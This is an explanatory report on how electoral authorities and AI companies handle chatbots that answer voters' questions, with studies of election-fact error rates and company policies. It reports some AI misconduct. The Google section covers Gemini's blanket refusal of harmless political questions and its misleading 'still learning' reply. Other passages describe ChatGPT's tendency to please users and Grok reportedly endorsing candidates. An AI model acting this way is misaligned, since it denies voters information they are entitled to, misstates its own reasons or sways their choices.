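# How electoral authorities regulate general-purpose chatbots that answer voters' questions

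## What happens when a voter asks a chatbot about an election?

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI service built for any subject, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Grok. In 2026, many people used these services before an election to find out how to register, what a candidate stands for or whom to choose.

Public authorities have responded in different ways. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE), which runs the country's elections and writes binding rules for them, bars companies from letting their chatbots recommend or rank candidates. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess and reduce risks to elections. Most other electoral authorities, meaning the public bodies that run or oversee elections, have issued warnings, written to companies or published their own information.

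### Three kinds of question

Ana, an invented voter, has moved from Recife to Belo Horizonte. Brazil votes for president on 4 October 2026, with a runoff on 25 October if nobody wins outright. In April, Ana opens a chatbot and types three questions.

She first asks how to move her registration to her new city, and by when. This is a question about voting procedure, and it has an official answer that anyone can check. The deadline is 6 May. The danger is that the chatbot gets a fact wrong. If it gives her a date in June, she will probably learn of the mistake after the register has closed, when nobody can fix it for her.

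Next she asks what the candidates would do about violent crime. Questions about candidates and policies also involve facts, but a short answer about half a dozen politicians has to leave out nearly everything, and the selection can favour one side even if every sentence is true. For *Boca de IA* (2026), researchers at ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, asked seven chatbots in March 2026 which presidential candidate was best on crime and violence. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, began with three right-wing politicians who had made security their theme, then described the right's proposals. It gave President Lula one line in a list, as a candidate seeking re-election. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, described the Lula government's proposed constitutional amendment on security but added that the plan was unlikely to win his party many votes. It then relayed analysts'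 criticism of hard-line policing. Supporters of either side could object to something in these replies, even though a fact-checker might find no errors.

Then Ana asks whom she should vote for. This question has no official answer, so the main issue is influence rather than accuracy. A company's product could push her towards a candidate, and millions of others use the same product, so regulators must decide whether it should do so at all. An answer that names a candidate as the best, or as the best for her, is a voting recommendation.

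Real conversations move from one kind of question to another. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT first replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose". Johnson told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and that he leans left on immigration. ChatGPT then compared the two Senate candidates on that issue. Each step is a policy question, but a voter who gets a comparison built around his own priorities has nearly received a recommendation, even if the chatbot never tells him whom to vote for.

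### How many voters ask

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used it or planned to use it to learn how to vote (12%), to learn how to register (10%), or to decide whom to vote for (10%).

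Labow fairly describes these users as few, since they are only a tenth of American adults. But that is still something like 25 million people, so McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, is equally fair in describing millions turning to AI for election information. The poll also combines people who had already asked a chatbot with people who only meant to.

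*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a somewhat lower number from an earlier survey. In May, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 people which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. Only 15% named an AI chatbot, against 68% for news articles, 62% for friends, family or colleagues and 53% for social media. The difference between 15% in May and 21% in September does not establish that use grew, because the two surveys asked different questions and sampled people differently. Change Research recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, while AP-NORC drew on a panel chosen by random sampling. A question about "chatbots" may also miss people who read an AI-written summary at the top of a search page and don't think of it as a chatbot.

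In Brazil the headline numbers are much higher, but they don't measure actual use, so they can't be compared with the American 21%. Geovana (2026), in *Mais da metade dos eleitores consideram usar IA nas suas decisões eleitorais*, reported in September that more than half of voters would consider using AI in their electoral decisions. Schelp (2026), in *Mais de 58% dos brasileiros acreditam que IA vai influenciar voto*, reported that more than 58% of Brazilians believe AI will influence votes. General use in Brazil is heavy. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, cite a 2025 OpenAI report that put the country among the top three for weekly ChatGPT use, with around 140 million messages a day. In the EU, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026, a step that requires at least 45 million average monthly users in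 the Union, though most of them are asking about other things.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A company does most of the work behind a chatbot's answer long before Ana types anything. It trains a large language model, the program at the core of the chatbot, on an enormous body of text until the model predicts well which word comes next. The model retains statistical patterns from that text about Brazilian politics, such as which names tend to occur with which parties, and which parties with which positions. It contains no table of candidates, so an engineer can't correct an error by editing a row. The text ends at some date, known as the training cutoff. In a further round of training, the company rewards some kinds of answer over others. This shapes the chatbot's tone and the subjects on which it declines to answer, and can also make it tend to agree with the user. Johnson noticed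 this tendency and called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser".

When Ana sends her question, the company's software puts standing instructions ahead of it, which she normally can't see, and sends both to the model. These instructions may give today's date, require neutrality on politics or have the model refer voting questions to an official site. The software also includes earlier messages in the conversation and, on some services, notes from past conversations and the user's rough location. In the ITS Rio test, one of Perplexity's answers ended with advice about electoral zones in Mateus Leme, a town in Minas Gerais. The question had mentioned no town, so the service had presumably inferred one.

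The chatbot may then search the web. If it does, the software retrieves pages and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from those passages and from what it learned in training. ITS Rio found references to news outlets or opinion polls in 55% of answers, but links to official sources such as the TSE or party websites in only 12%. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave press or poll references in every answer, while Gemini and Claude each did so in 31%. References help a voter check an answer but don't guarantee that it is accurate. Perplexity gave them in 92% of its answers and still had the highest rate of invented or badly wrong statements.

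Last, the model writes the answer one fragment at a time, usually choosing each partly at random. A refusal can come from any of these stages. Training may have made it likely, the standing instructions may require it, or a separate filter may catch the question and substitute a stock reply. Ana sees the same polite paragraph in each case. Outside researchers also have little information. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies don't disclose how they train commercial models or choose sources, so it is hard to know what biases might shape the answers.

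### Why answers differ, and why they go stale

The same question can therefore get different answers for many reasons. ITS Rio tried to remove one of them, the user's history, by opening a new free account on each service and starting a fresh conversation for each question. The answers still differed. When asked who to vote for or who was best, Grok and Perplexity ordered the candidates every time, ChatGPT did so in 82% of answers, Claude in 17% and Meta AI never. The researchers counted any ordering, including a list that followed the opinion polls, and asked each chatbot only about a dozen questions, so the middle figures are rough, but the gap between always and never is too wide for that to explain. Since the accounts were blank and the wording was identical, the differences come mostly from the companies' choices about training, instructions and search.

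The newspaper Correio Braziliense also got different answers from different platforms when it ran its own test in August, Lopes (2026) reported in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*. A single service can also change over time. Before his long September session, Johnson had once raised politics with ChatGPT and got little more than a refusal. OpenAI may have changed the model or its instructions in between, or he may have worded things differently, but he had no way to find out.

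Some features of chatbots' answers barely vary. The Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution, examined answers that named both Lula and his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports that Lula came first in 98.7% of them and adds that this is no sign of political preference. That seems right, or at least the number alone can't establish a preference. Alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first, but Lula is the sitting president and led many of the polls that chatbots were citing earlier in the year, and either fact could explain the order.

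Chatbots' answers can also be out of date. In reply to the crime question in March, Perplexity placed Ronaldo Caiado, the governor of Goiás, in the party União Brasil, while Claude placed him in the PSD. Perplexity also presented Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, as a presidential hopeful, but according to Claude's answer he had ruled out running. On another question, ChatGPT named Jair Bolsonaro as the right-wing contender, while a Gemini answer from the same round noted that he was ineligible and that his party had put forward his son Flávio.

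Chatbots are likely to give the wrong party for politicians who have recently switched. If a governor changes party in January, years of articles still name the old party, and a model trained on them will repeat it unless it runs a search, finds a recent page and gives that page enough weight. Older pages also stay online, so a search can return the wrong party with a citation attached. Chatbots can also get the current year wrong. When asked who was running "this year", Meta AI replied that it had found no specific information on presidential candidates, which ITS Rio attributed to a failure to recognise that the year was 2026. Claude's answer to a similar question placed the election in October 2026, "not in 2025", although nobody had mentioned 2025.

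An answer that is right when Ana reads it can also be wrong by the time she votes. In April, Brazil has only would-be candidates, because the parties choose their candidates at conventions later in the year and then register them with the TSE.

### Where older election law falls short

Legislators wrote most election law for speakers other than chatbots. Campaigns have to report what they spend, and advertisers have to say who paid. Broadcasters in many countries have to give candidates fair access to airtime, and social networks may have to remove an unlawful post after a complaint or a court order. In writing these rules, legislators assumed that someone with a stake in the result would publish a message to many people, and that the message would stay available long enough for a rival, a journalist or a judge to examine it.

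Ana's conversation fits almost none of this. The company's system wrote the answer at her request, and only for her. No campaign paid for it, and no third party posted it. A rival candidate harmed by a slanted answer will probably never see it, and he may get different words if he types in the same question. A removal order would do little, since there is no post to take down and the next voter's answer doesn't exist yet. Her request complicates matters further because it makes the exchange look less like propaganda and more like advice from a well-read friend.

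The TSE first included generative AI in Brazil's election rules for the 2024 municipal elections. According to Michelotti and Dourado, it required advertisers to disclose any use of AI in political advertisements. That duty did not cover chatbots' answers to voters who asked for advice. For 2026, the court directly regulated the companies that offer AI systems, and the new prohibition applies even when the user asks for a recommendation.

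### Who has power over the companies

Most electoral authorities can't fine a software company for a chatbot's bad answer, inspect the company's instructions to the model or order it to change its product. They can publicly correct a false polling date, warn voters or ask the company to change something. Their usual work is to keep the electoral register, run or supervise the vote, publish official information and regulate party and candidate finances. In the United States, state and local officials run elections, and the Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance law for federal races. Britain's Electoral Commission registers parties and oversees their spending.

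The TSE is unusual because it oversees the electoral system, makes rules, enforces them and judges the disputes. Michelotti and Dourado call it Brazil's de facto AI regulator, and they mean this as a criticism. They say the court is filling a gap left by the legislature, where a general AI bill was still stuck in the lower house in March 2026. They argue that its judges have limited technical expertise and that its authority is limited to electoral matters. The court revises its rules every two years, with little time to deliberate, and it struggles to trace small AI firms with no office in Brazil. Some of these arguments would apply to any election body that regulated chatbots, since elections are periodic and chatbots change all year round.

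So the task often goes to regulators with powers over companies. A platform regulator may be able to demand documents, order an audit and impose fines, and it works between elections as well as during them. In the EU, the European Commission has this role for the largest services. Data protection authorities can also be involved, because a voter who talks through a ballot as Johnson did reveals his political opinions in detail, and EU law gives such data special protection. Their powers cover what the company does with what he says. They are much less useful against a wrong registration deadline. The electoral authority could spot that error at once, but it usually has no power to make the company correct it.

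## How often do chatbots get election facts wrong?

In October 2026, chatbots and AI search tools gave American voters a wrong or outdated fact in about one of every seven answers on how to vote. The number comes from a test that Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned before the midterm elections of 3 November. Other researchers who tested chatbots ahead of the same elections published failure rates from 0% to 90%. The rates vary partly because the chatbots differ, but also because the researchers asked different questions and disagreed about what counts as a failure.

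### The October test

The firm Dewey Digital tested AI platforms with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). It asked about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions covered voting procedure, likely winners, and candidates' backgrounds and policies.

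Gardner reports that 13.9% of answers about voting procedure in an October sample contained at least one claim that was wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The lower rate is the better guide to harm because some factual mistakes don't harm voters, such as a wrong date for a primary that has already taken place.

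The average also combines products with very different error rates. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

NPR reported the companies' replies in November. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. A developer interface lets programmers send questions directly to the model, without the standing instructions, filters and links to official sources that a company may add in its own app. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on Claude's web version. If the match was close, missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Checking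 that would require putting the same questions to Copilot again.

Dewey Digital also tested Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Chatbots returned a refusal, an error message or a blank for 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Addresses, deadlines and lists of candidates

In the same month, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots a harder task for The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They supplied addresses in every US county and asked for a guide to all the races and candidates on the ballot there. Every address has a House race, so a useful guide has to identify the congressional district. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% named no district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. For an address in Wyoming, Claude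 presented a candidate for state treasurer and a candidate for superintendent of schools as opponents for the US Senate.

Some of these mistakes came from web pages that the chatbots retrieved. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a small website that contains a lot of AI-generated text and had made the same mistake. The site's owner was surprised that ChatGPT had used it, and corrected the page. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and had paused the assistant's ability to make voter guides. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT handles such requests after the reporters contacted the company. These changes helped voters, but they also mean that nobody can repeat the test on the same products.

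Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, looked more closely at state voting rules in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In June 2026, they asked six models 15 voting questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. They reached five models through developer interfaces and typed the questions for the sixth, Meta's Muse Spark, into its chatbot by hand. The team first compiled a full answer to each question from official sources. An AI model then compared the chatbots' answers with this key, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

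Their analysts judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 89% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish the overall figure fell to 55%, mostly because answers with the right core information left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. The team deliberately picked states with changing or disputed rules, so these results probably exaggerate how often chatbots fail nationwide.

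Many of the errors followed a change in the law. Arizona voters whose ballot signature fails a check had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem, but every model except Gemini gave the older deadline of five business days. In 2024, Minnesota stopped requiring a registered voter or a notary to witness an absentee ballot, but the models often still stated the requirement. A Pennsylvania court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could not by itself disqualify a mail ballot. All six models missed this in at least one of the two languages.

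The wording of the question also mattered. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an identity document on the ballot envelope, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 explained what happens without them. Voters who have never heard of the rule can only ask broad questions, so researchers who ask only narrow ones will overestimate how helpful chatbots are.

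States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Researchers at the American organisation tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries with common voting questions, using the public websites. They found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in either in January and February 2026.

The products may well have improved, but the researchers tested them differently in the two rounds. In the first, they asked three questions in six states, and in the second they asked a wider set in three states. Around 2 February, Google also stopped writing summaries for many election searches and showed lists of links instead. At least 79 of the 402 responses in the second round were such lists, which can't contain false statements because they make no factual claims.

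The researchers also graded omissions separately from errors. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Its error rate was still 0% because the people it named were real candidates. The published percentages fit 16 answers out of 18, a sample too small for the exact rate to mean much. Arizona was the worst case, with at least nine declared candidates and registration still open. A voter who assumes such a list is complete may never learn about the other candidates.

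Chatbots have also made election errors outside the United States. In May 2026, before the election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, journalists at BBC Wales posed as fictional voters and questioned chatbots. CARE (2026), a British Christian charity, reports that they asked about local candidates, the voting system and whom to support. According to Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, chatbots gave the wrong constituency and named people who were not standing there. Wales was using new constituencies and a new voting system, so most existing writing about Senedd elections was out of date.

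### One set of answers, several error rates

The test by de la Fuente and colleagues shows how much the error rate depends on the definition of "wrong". They asked six models fifteen questions for each of ten states, which produced 900 answers in English. Analysts graded each answer as accurate and complete, correct but incomplete or unclear, outdated, or inaccurate for some other reason.

If every answer that is not both accurate and complete counts as a failure, the failure rate is 29%, or about 260 answers. If only outdated and inaccurate answers count, the rate is 12%, or about 110 answers. If outdated answers are also excluded because they were once true, it is 6%, or about 55 answers. Someone could honestly report any of these rates, and the highest is almost five times the lowest.

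The strictest of the three definitions counts a missing detail as a failure even if many voters wouldn't need it. The most lenient doesn't count the old Arizona deadline as a failure, although a voter who relied on it could lose her vote. The middle definition makes the most sense for voting-procedure questions, provided it also counts omissions that would stop a voter from casting a valid ballot. The analysts meant their "incomplete" grade to cover roughly these omissions, but it also included answers that merely lacked useful details.

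The error rate also depends on how refusals are counted. In the Washington Post test, only 52% of the chatbots' guides named a district, and 22% of those named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all guides. But a voter who wanted to know her district got the right answer only about 41% of the time, and a wrong answer or none the other 59%. Schaul and Duncan note that ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often only because they usually gave no district. A company could reduce its chatbot's error rate to zero by having it refuse every question, which may be better than giving wrong answers but would leave voters without the information they asked for.

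The highest published rate depends on an even broader definition. Forum AI, a company that has experts judge chatbots' answers, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failing answers had none. The newsletter Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, lists a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet among the flaws that counted. Its headline nevertheless describes the tools as "wrong 90% of the time".

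### Why the results don't form a trend

In 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European research groups, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states and found factual errors in about a third of its answers. In 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, put common questions about the European Parliament election to four chatbots in ten languages and judged none of the chatbots reliable. The same year, the German newsroom Correctiv found that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5 gave inaccurate political information and invented sources, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*.

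AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports the best-known early test, held in the United States in January 2024. More than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models and judged about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Nevada has let people register on election day since 2019, but CBS News reported that four of the five chatbots said registration would close weeks earlier. The organisers later said in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that they had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Anthropic's 2026 objection therefore also applies to this test.

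Today's models almost certainly make fewer mistakes than those of 2024, few of which could search the web. But the published error rates, which were a half in early 2024 and a seventh in late 2026, can't be used to measure the improvement, because each group of researchers measured something different.

| Test | Questions | Graders | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, January 2024 | 26 questions voters might ask | Election officials and other experts | Most graders called the answer inaccurate | About 50% |
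| States United, early 2026 | Common questions in three states | The organisation's researchers | A checkable claim contradicted official sources | 0% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg, May 2026 | Elections, within a wider test on news | Experts | Factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 15 per state in ten states with changing or disputed rules | An AI model, then seven analysts | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate (English) | 29% |
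| Gardner, October 2026 | Google autocomplete searches on voting | Dewey Digital | A stated fact was wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Voter guides for addresses in every county | Washington Post journalists | Wrong district, where the guide named one | 22% |

Chance makes chatbots' accuracy harder to compare, since a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model, state and language, for a total of 150 English answers per model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 64% and Muse Spark 61%, a difference of four answers. With 150 independent answers and a true rate of 64%, chance alone would usually shift the measured rate by up to 8 points in either direction. The 38-answer gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet is much too large to be due to chance.

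Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, because every product faces the same questions and graders. Several of these comparisons gave similar results across tests. Claude did markedly worse than ChatGPT in the tests by Gardner and by de la Fuente and colleagues, and in the Washington Post test Claude and Alexa named the wrong district most often. The chatbots did worse in Spanish than in English both times researchers compared the two. In June, the models had trouble with recently changed rules. In October, one of Google's answers to the Post's reporters still described a congressman as running for re-election, although he had announced his retirement in January.

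Even a well-made test describes chatbots only as they were that week. OpenAI, Google and the other companies replace their models several times a year and can change the models' standing instructions overnight. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) addressed this by questioning the same models repeatedly through the campaign season. Most of the groups that tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms published only one or two rounds of results.

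### What a regulator would need from a test

Journalists can warn voters after finding a few dozen bad answers, but a regulator that wants to order a company to change its product has to show that the product, as voters use it, gives harmful answers often enough to justify the order. The company's lawyers will look for gaps in the evidence.

Researchers like developer interfaces because a program can send thousands of questions through them, but de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the answers may differ from those in the public app. A regulator could collect its main evidence from the app and use the developer interface only where a side-by-side sample gives similar results. Innovating for the Public Good reports making this kind of comparison for Claude. A regulator would have to publish the figures from both the app and the developer interface.

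Tests of chatbots should use questions from real voters and include more than a single message. Google's autocomplete suggestions are a reasonable start, but people type differently into a chatbot than into a search box, adding personal details and asking follow-up questions. The best evidence of what voters ask is in the chatbot companies' conversation records. Outside researchers can't obtain a sample of these records, but a regulator with the power to demand data could get one with the personal details removed.

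Each question also needs a dated official answer. The electoral authority is the obvious body to write this answer key, because it publishes the rules. It would have to update the key whenever a court or legislature changed a rule, and keep the old versions. Otherwise a company could say, perhaps correctly, that its chatbot's answer was true on the day of the test. Two people should then grade each answer separately, without knowing which chatbot wrote it, and the regulator should publish how often they agree. It should report harmful errors, harmless errors, omissions and refusals separately, so that readers can tell what a headline error rate includes.

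The regulator would also have to repeat the test. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI systems affect politics and have a say in it. For voting procedure, repeated testing also has a more practical purpose, because a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline does its damage in the weeks before registration closes, and a report published just before polling day comes too late.

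Repeating a test can also show whether complaints have any effect. In 2024, AlgorithmWatch put 817 prompts about three German state elections to Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models. It told the companies what it had found for the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September, then checked the answers about Brandenburg, which voted three weeks later, and found that only Microsoft's had changed. A regulator could go further by setting companies a deadline for corrections and then asking the questions again.

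A regulator couldn't work out from these findings how much harm the errors do, because that depends on what voters would have read instead. Gardner argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right shouldn't provide them. But that would also take away the correct answers, and some voters would turn to an outdated web page or a badly informed friend. The British government's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. However, a reader can learn a good deal about a political issue from an imperfect answer, while a voter given the wrong registration deadline can miss the chance to vote. To measure that harm, researchers would have to give some voters a chatbot and others a search engine or an official website, then compare how many in each group found the right date.

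## What rules do the companies set for themselves?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now have much the same rules for how their chatbots handle elections. The chatbots should answer questions about voting procedure and point to a reliable source, describe candidates and policies without taking a side, and leave the choice to the voter. Google adopted this approach late. In 2024, its Gemini chatbot did not answer most questions about elections.

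The other large companies have published much less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared their statements in June. Meta's election statement covered labels on AI-generated content and covert influence campaigns, but Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its promises from before the 2024 elections. xAI, the maker of Grok, had no clear election policy. The last three rows of the table are based on this survey.

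| Company | Voting procedure | Candidates and policies | Whom to vote for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer, with links to official sources in the US and to web sources elsewhere | Answer objectively, with web sources | No rule by name; stay objective and don't steer the user |
| Google | Answer, with official data and links | Answer, sometimes drawing on several sources | Offer a range of perspectives |
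| Anthropic | Answer, and show a banner linking to a trusted site | Treat each viewpoint in equal depth | Help users reach their own conclusions |
| Microsoft | Point to reliable sources on Bing (a 2023 promise) | No election rule found | No election rule found |
| Meta | No election rule found for Meta AI | No election rule found for Meta AI | No election rule found for Meta AI |
| xAI | No clear policy | No clear policy | No clear policy; Grok reportedly endorses candidates |

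### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. One of them, the Model Spec, describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed with Brazil's electoral court in August, summarises the December 2025 version. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to take an objective point of view where users would expect one, and not to argue for or against political positions. ChatGPT shouldn't pursue an agenda of its own, or steer people by hiding facts, by stressing some and leaving out others, or by refusing to discuss a subject because it is politically sensitive. It also shouldn't help anyone manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. For example, OpenAI says it should refuse a request for ways to set Indian voters against their government.

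None of the rules in that summary mentions voting recommendations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as objective by default, "with the user in control", but user control makes objectivity harder to apply. Suppose Ana lists her priorities and asks which candidate fits them best. The rules could be read to support either naming a candidate or only describing the differences. If ChatGPT names one, it has applied her criteria and arguably has no agenda of its own, but it has also told her whom to vote for. If it only describes the differences, it stays objective but doesn't give her what she asked for.

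OpenAI's usage policies govern what people may do with its products, so they matter more to campaigns than to voters. They prohibit election interference, attempts to discourage people from voting, and mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may not use ChatGPT to write its bulk emails, tailor appeals to individual voters or decide which voter receives which message, and it may not run a public campaign chatbot on OpenAI's models. Its staff may still use ChatGPT to draft a speech, summarise polls for internal use or brainstorm slogans.

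Bernard noticed that OpenAI's formal policy, which bans any use for political campaigning, is broader than its election page. Campaign staff who read both could fairly wonder whether the slogans are allowed. Anthropic is more permissive, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfil.

OpenAI also refuses political advertising. Its ban covers advertisements for or against candidates, parties and referendums, appeals to vote or stay at home, and advocacy on issues such as taxes, immigration and climate policy. In 2026 the company began showing advertisements in some of its consumer products, and without the ban a campaign could have paid to appear beside ChatGPT's answer to a question about its opponent. OpenAI has committed to the ban only for "this cycle", so it could sell that space to campaigns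 at a later election.

OpenAI announced its 2026 election plans on 27 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026), and updated them on 20 October. For American users, ChatGPT now draws on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials. Answers also link to official sources. After polls close in the US and Brazil, ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the Associated Press. *OpenAI partners with AP, targets cyber threats in major election integrity push* reports that OpenAI's licence for this data runs through the 2028 US elections.

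In 2024, ChatGPT mostly referred voters to other sources. It directed users who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by US state election officials, and from election day it suggested that those who asked about results check the Associated Press, Reuters or their election board (OpenAI, 2024). ChatGPT now supplies the information itself, which helps voters who would not have followed the link, provided the data are correct and arrive in time. OpenAI reported the Democracy Works data as live in its update of 20 October, two weeks before the midterms. Registration had already closed in many states by then, so if the feature was new that week, it came too late to help people there register.

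Brazilians got the vote counts but nothing equivalent to the Democracy Works data. To answer Ana's question about moving her registration, ChatGPT would have to rely on an ordinary web search or on what it learned in training.

### Google's restriction of election questions in Gemini

Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot answered. The Guardian's *Google's AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024) reported that Google had extended the restriction to India and other countries with elections in 2024. Google said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". Users who asked about candidates or parties got a reply that Gemini was still learning how to answer the question and that they should try Google Search. The wording was misleading, because Google had decided that Gemini shouldn't answer.

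The filter blocked far more than election questions. When Fox News tested Gemini in early 2024, it wouldn't explain the difference between the Republican and Democratic parties, describe Joe Biden or Donald Trump, or discuss whether the southern US border was secure. Politicians' names and party labels seem to have been enough to trigger the filter. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reported that Gemini also refused questions about a gunman's attempt to kill Trump that July. Google said it did not block every election question, but 9to5Google noted that the company gave no examples of ones Gemini would answer.

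Later in 2024, Google extended the restriction to the AI summaries above its search results, to custom versions of Gemini and to image generation. Gemini still avoided politics, among other subjects, when Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) tested it in March 2025.

A year later, Gemini was answering the ITS Rio researchers' questions about Brazilian presidential candidates. But Google had become stricter in search, where it switched from AI summaries to lists of links in February 2026. States United found that the switch affected election searches more than others, though not consistently. In June, Bernard got election answers from both Gemini and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, while the default search page still left out AI-written text.

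Google changed course again before the midterms. On 9 September, Richardson (2026) announced official voting data and Associated Press results for AI Mode, the AI summaries and the Gemini app in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. The same day, Democracy Works (2026) said in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* that the data was available in search and coming to the Gemini app "soon". For a while, the quality of a voter's answer could depend on which Google product she used.

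Google's current policy, set out in *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, is that Gemini should give voting requirements, dates and results with links to official sites, and offer a range of perspectives when someone asks for its opinion. *Plano de Conformidade*, Google's filing in Brazil, says Gemini should also offer a range of perspectives when asked what is best or worst, and shouldn't promote one viewpoint on controversial political issues. Google concedes in the filing that Gemini may still reproduce partisan views from its training data.

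Refusing all election questions prevents wrong answers, and many people only had to do one extra search. The refusal was a bigger problem for anyone who didn't know what to search for. Someone who asks a vague question about voting by mail may need a follow-up question or a plain explanation, which a search box doesn't provide. Gemini also refused harmless questions, such as how the two parties differed. Some of the people it refused presumably asked another chatbot instead, and any who chose Grok were using a product with no clear election policy.

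A company can refer voters to a better source without refusing to answer. When someone on Claude.ai asks about registration, polling places or election dates, Claude answers and the site displays a banner. For the midterms, the banner linked to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, and Anthropic promised a similar one for Brazil. Anthropic also tested whether Claude searches the web for current information by asking two models more than 600 questions about the midterms. The models ran a search for 92% and 95% of the questions. But a search doesn't guarantee a right answer, and Claude still did badly in Dewey Digital's October test.

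### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Both companies published bias tests in late 2025, at a time of political pressure. That July, President Trump had barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy for "ideological agendas". Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology.

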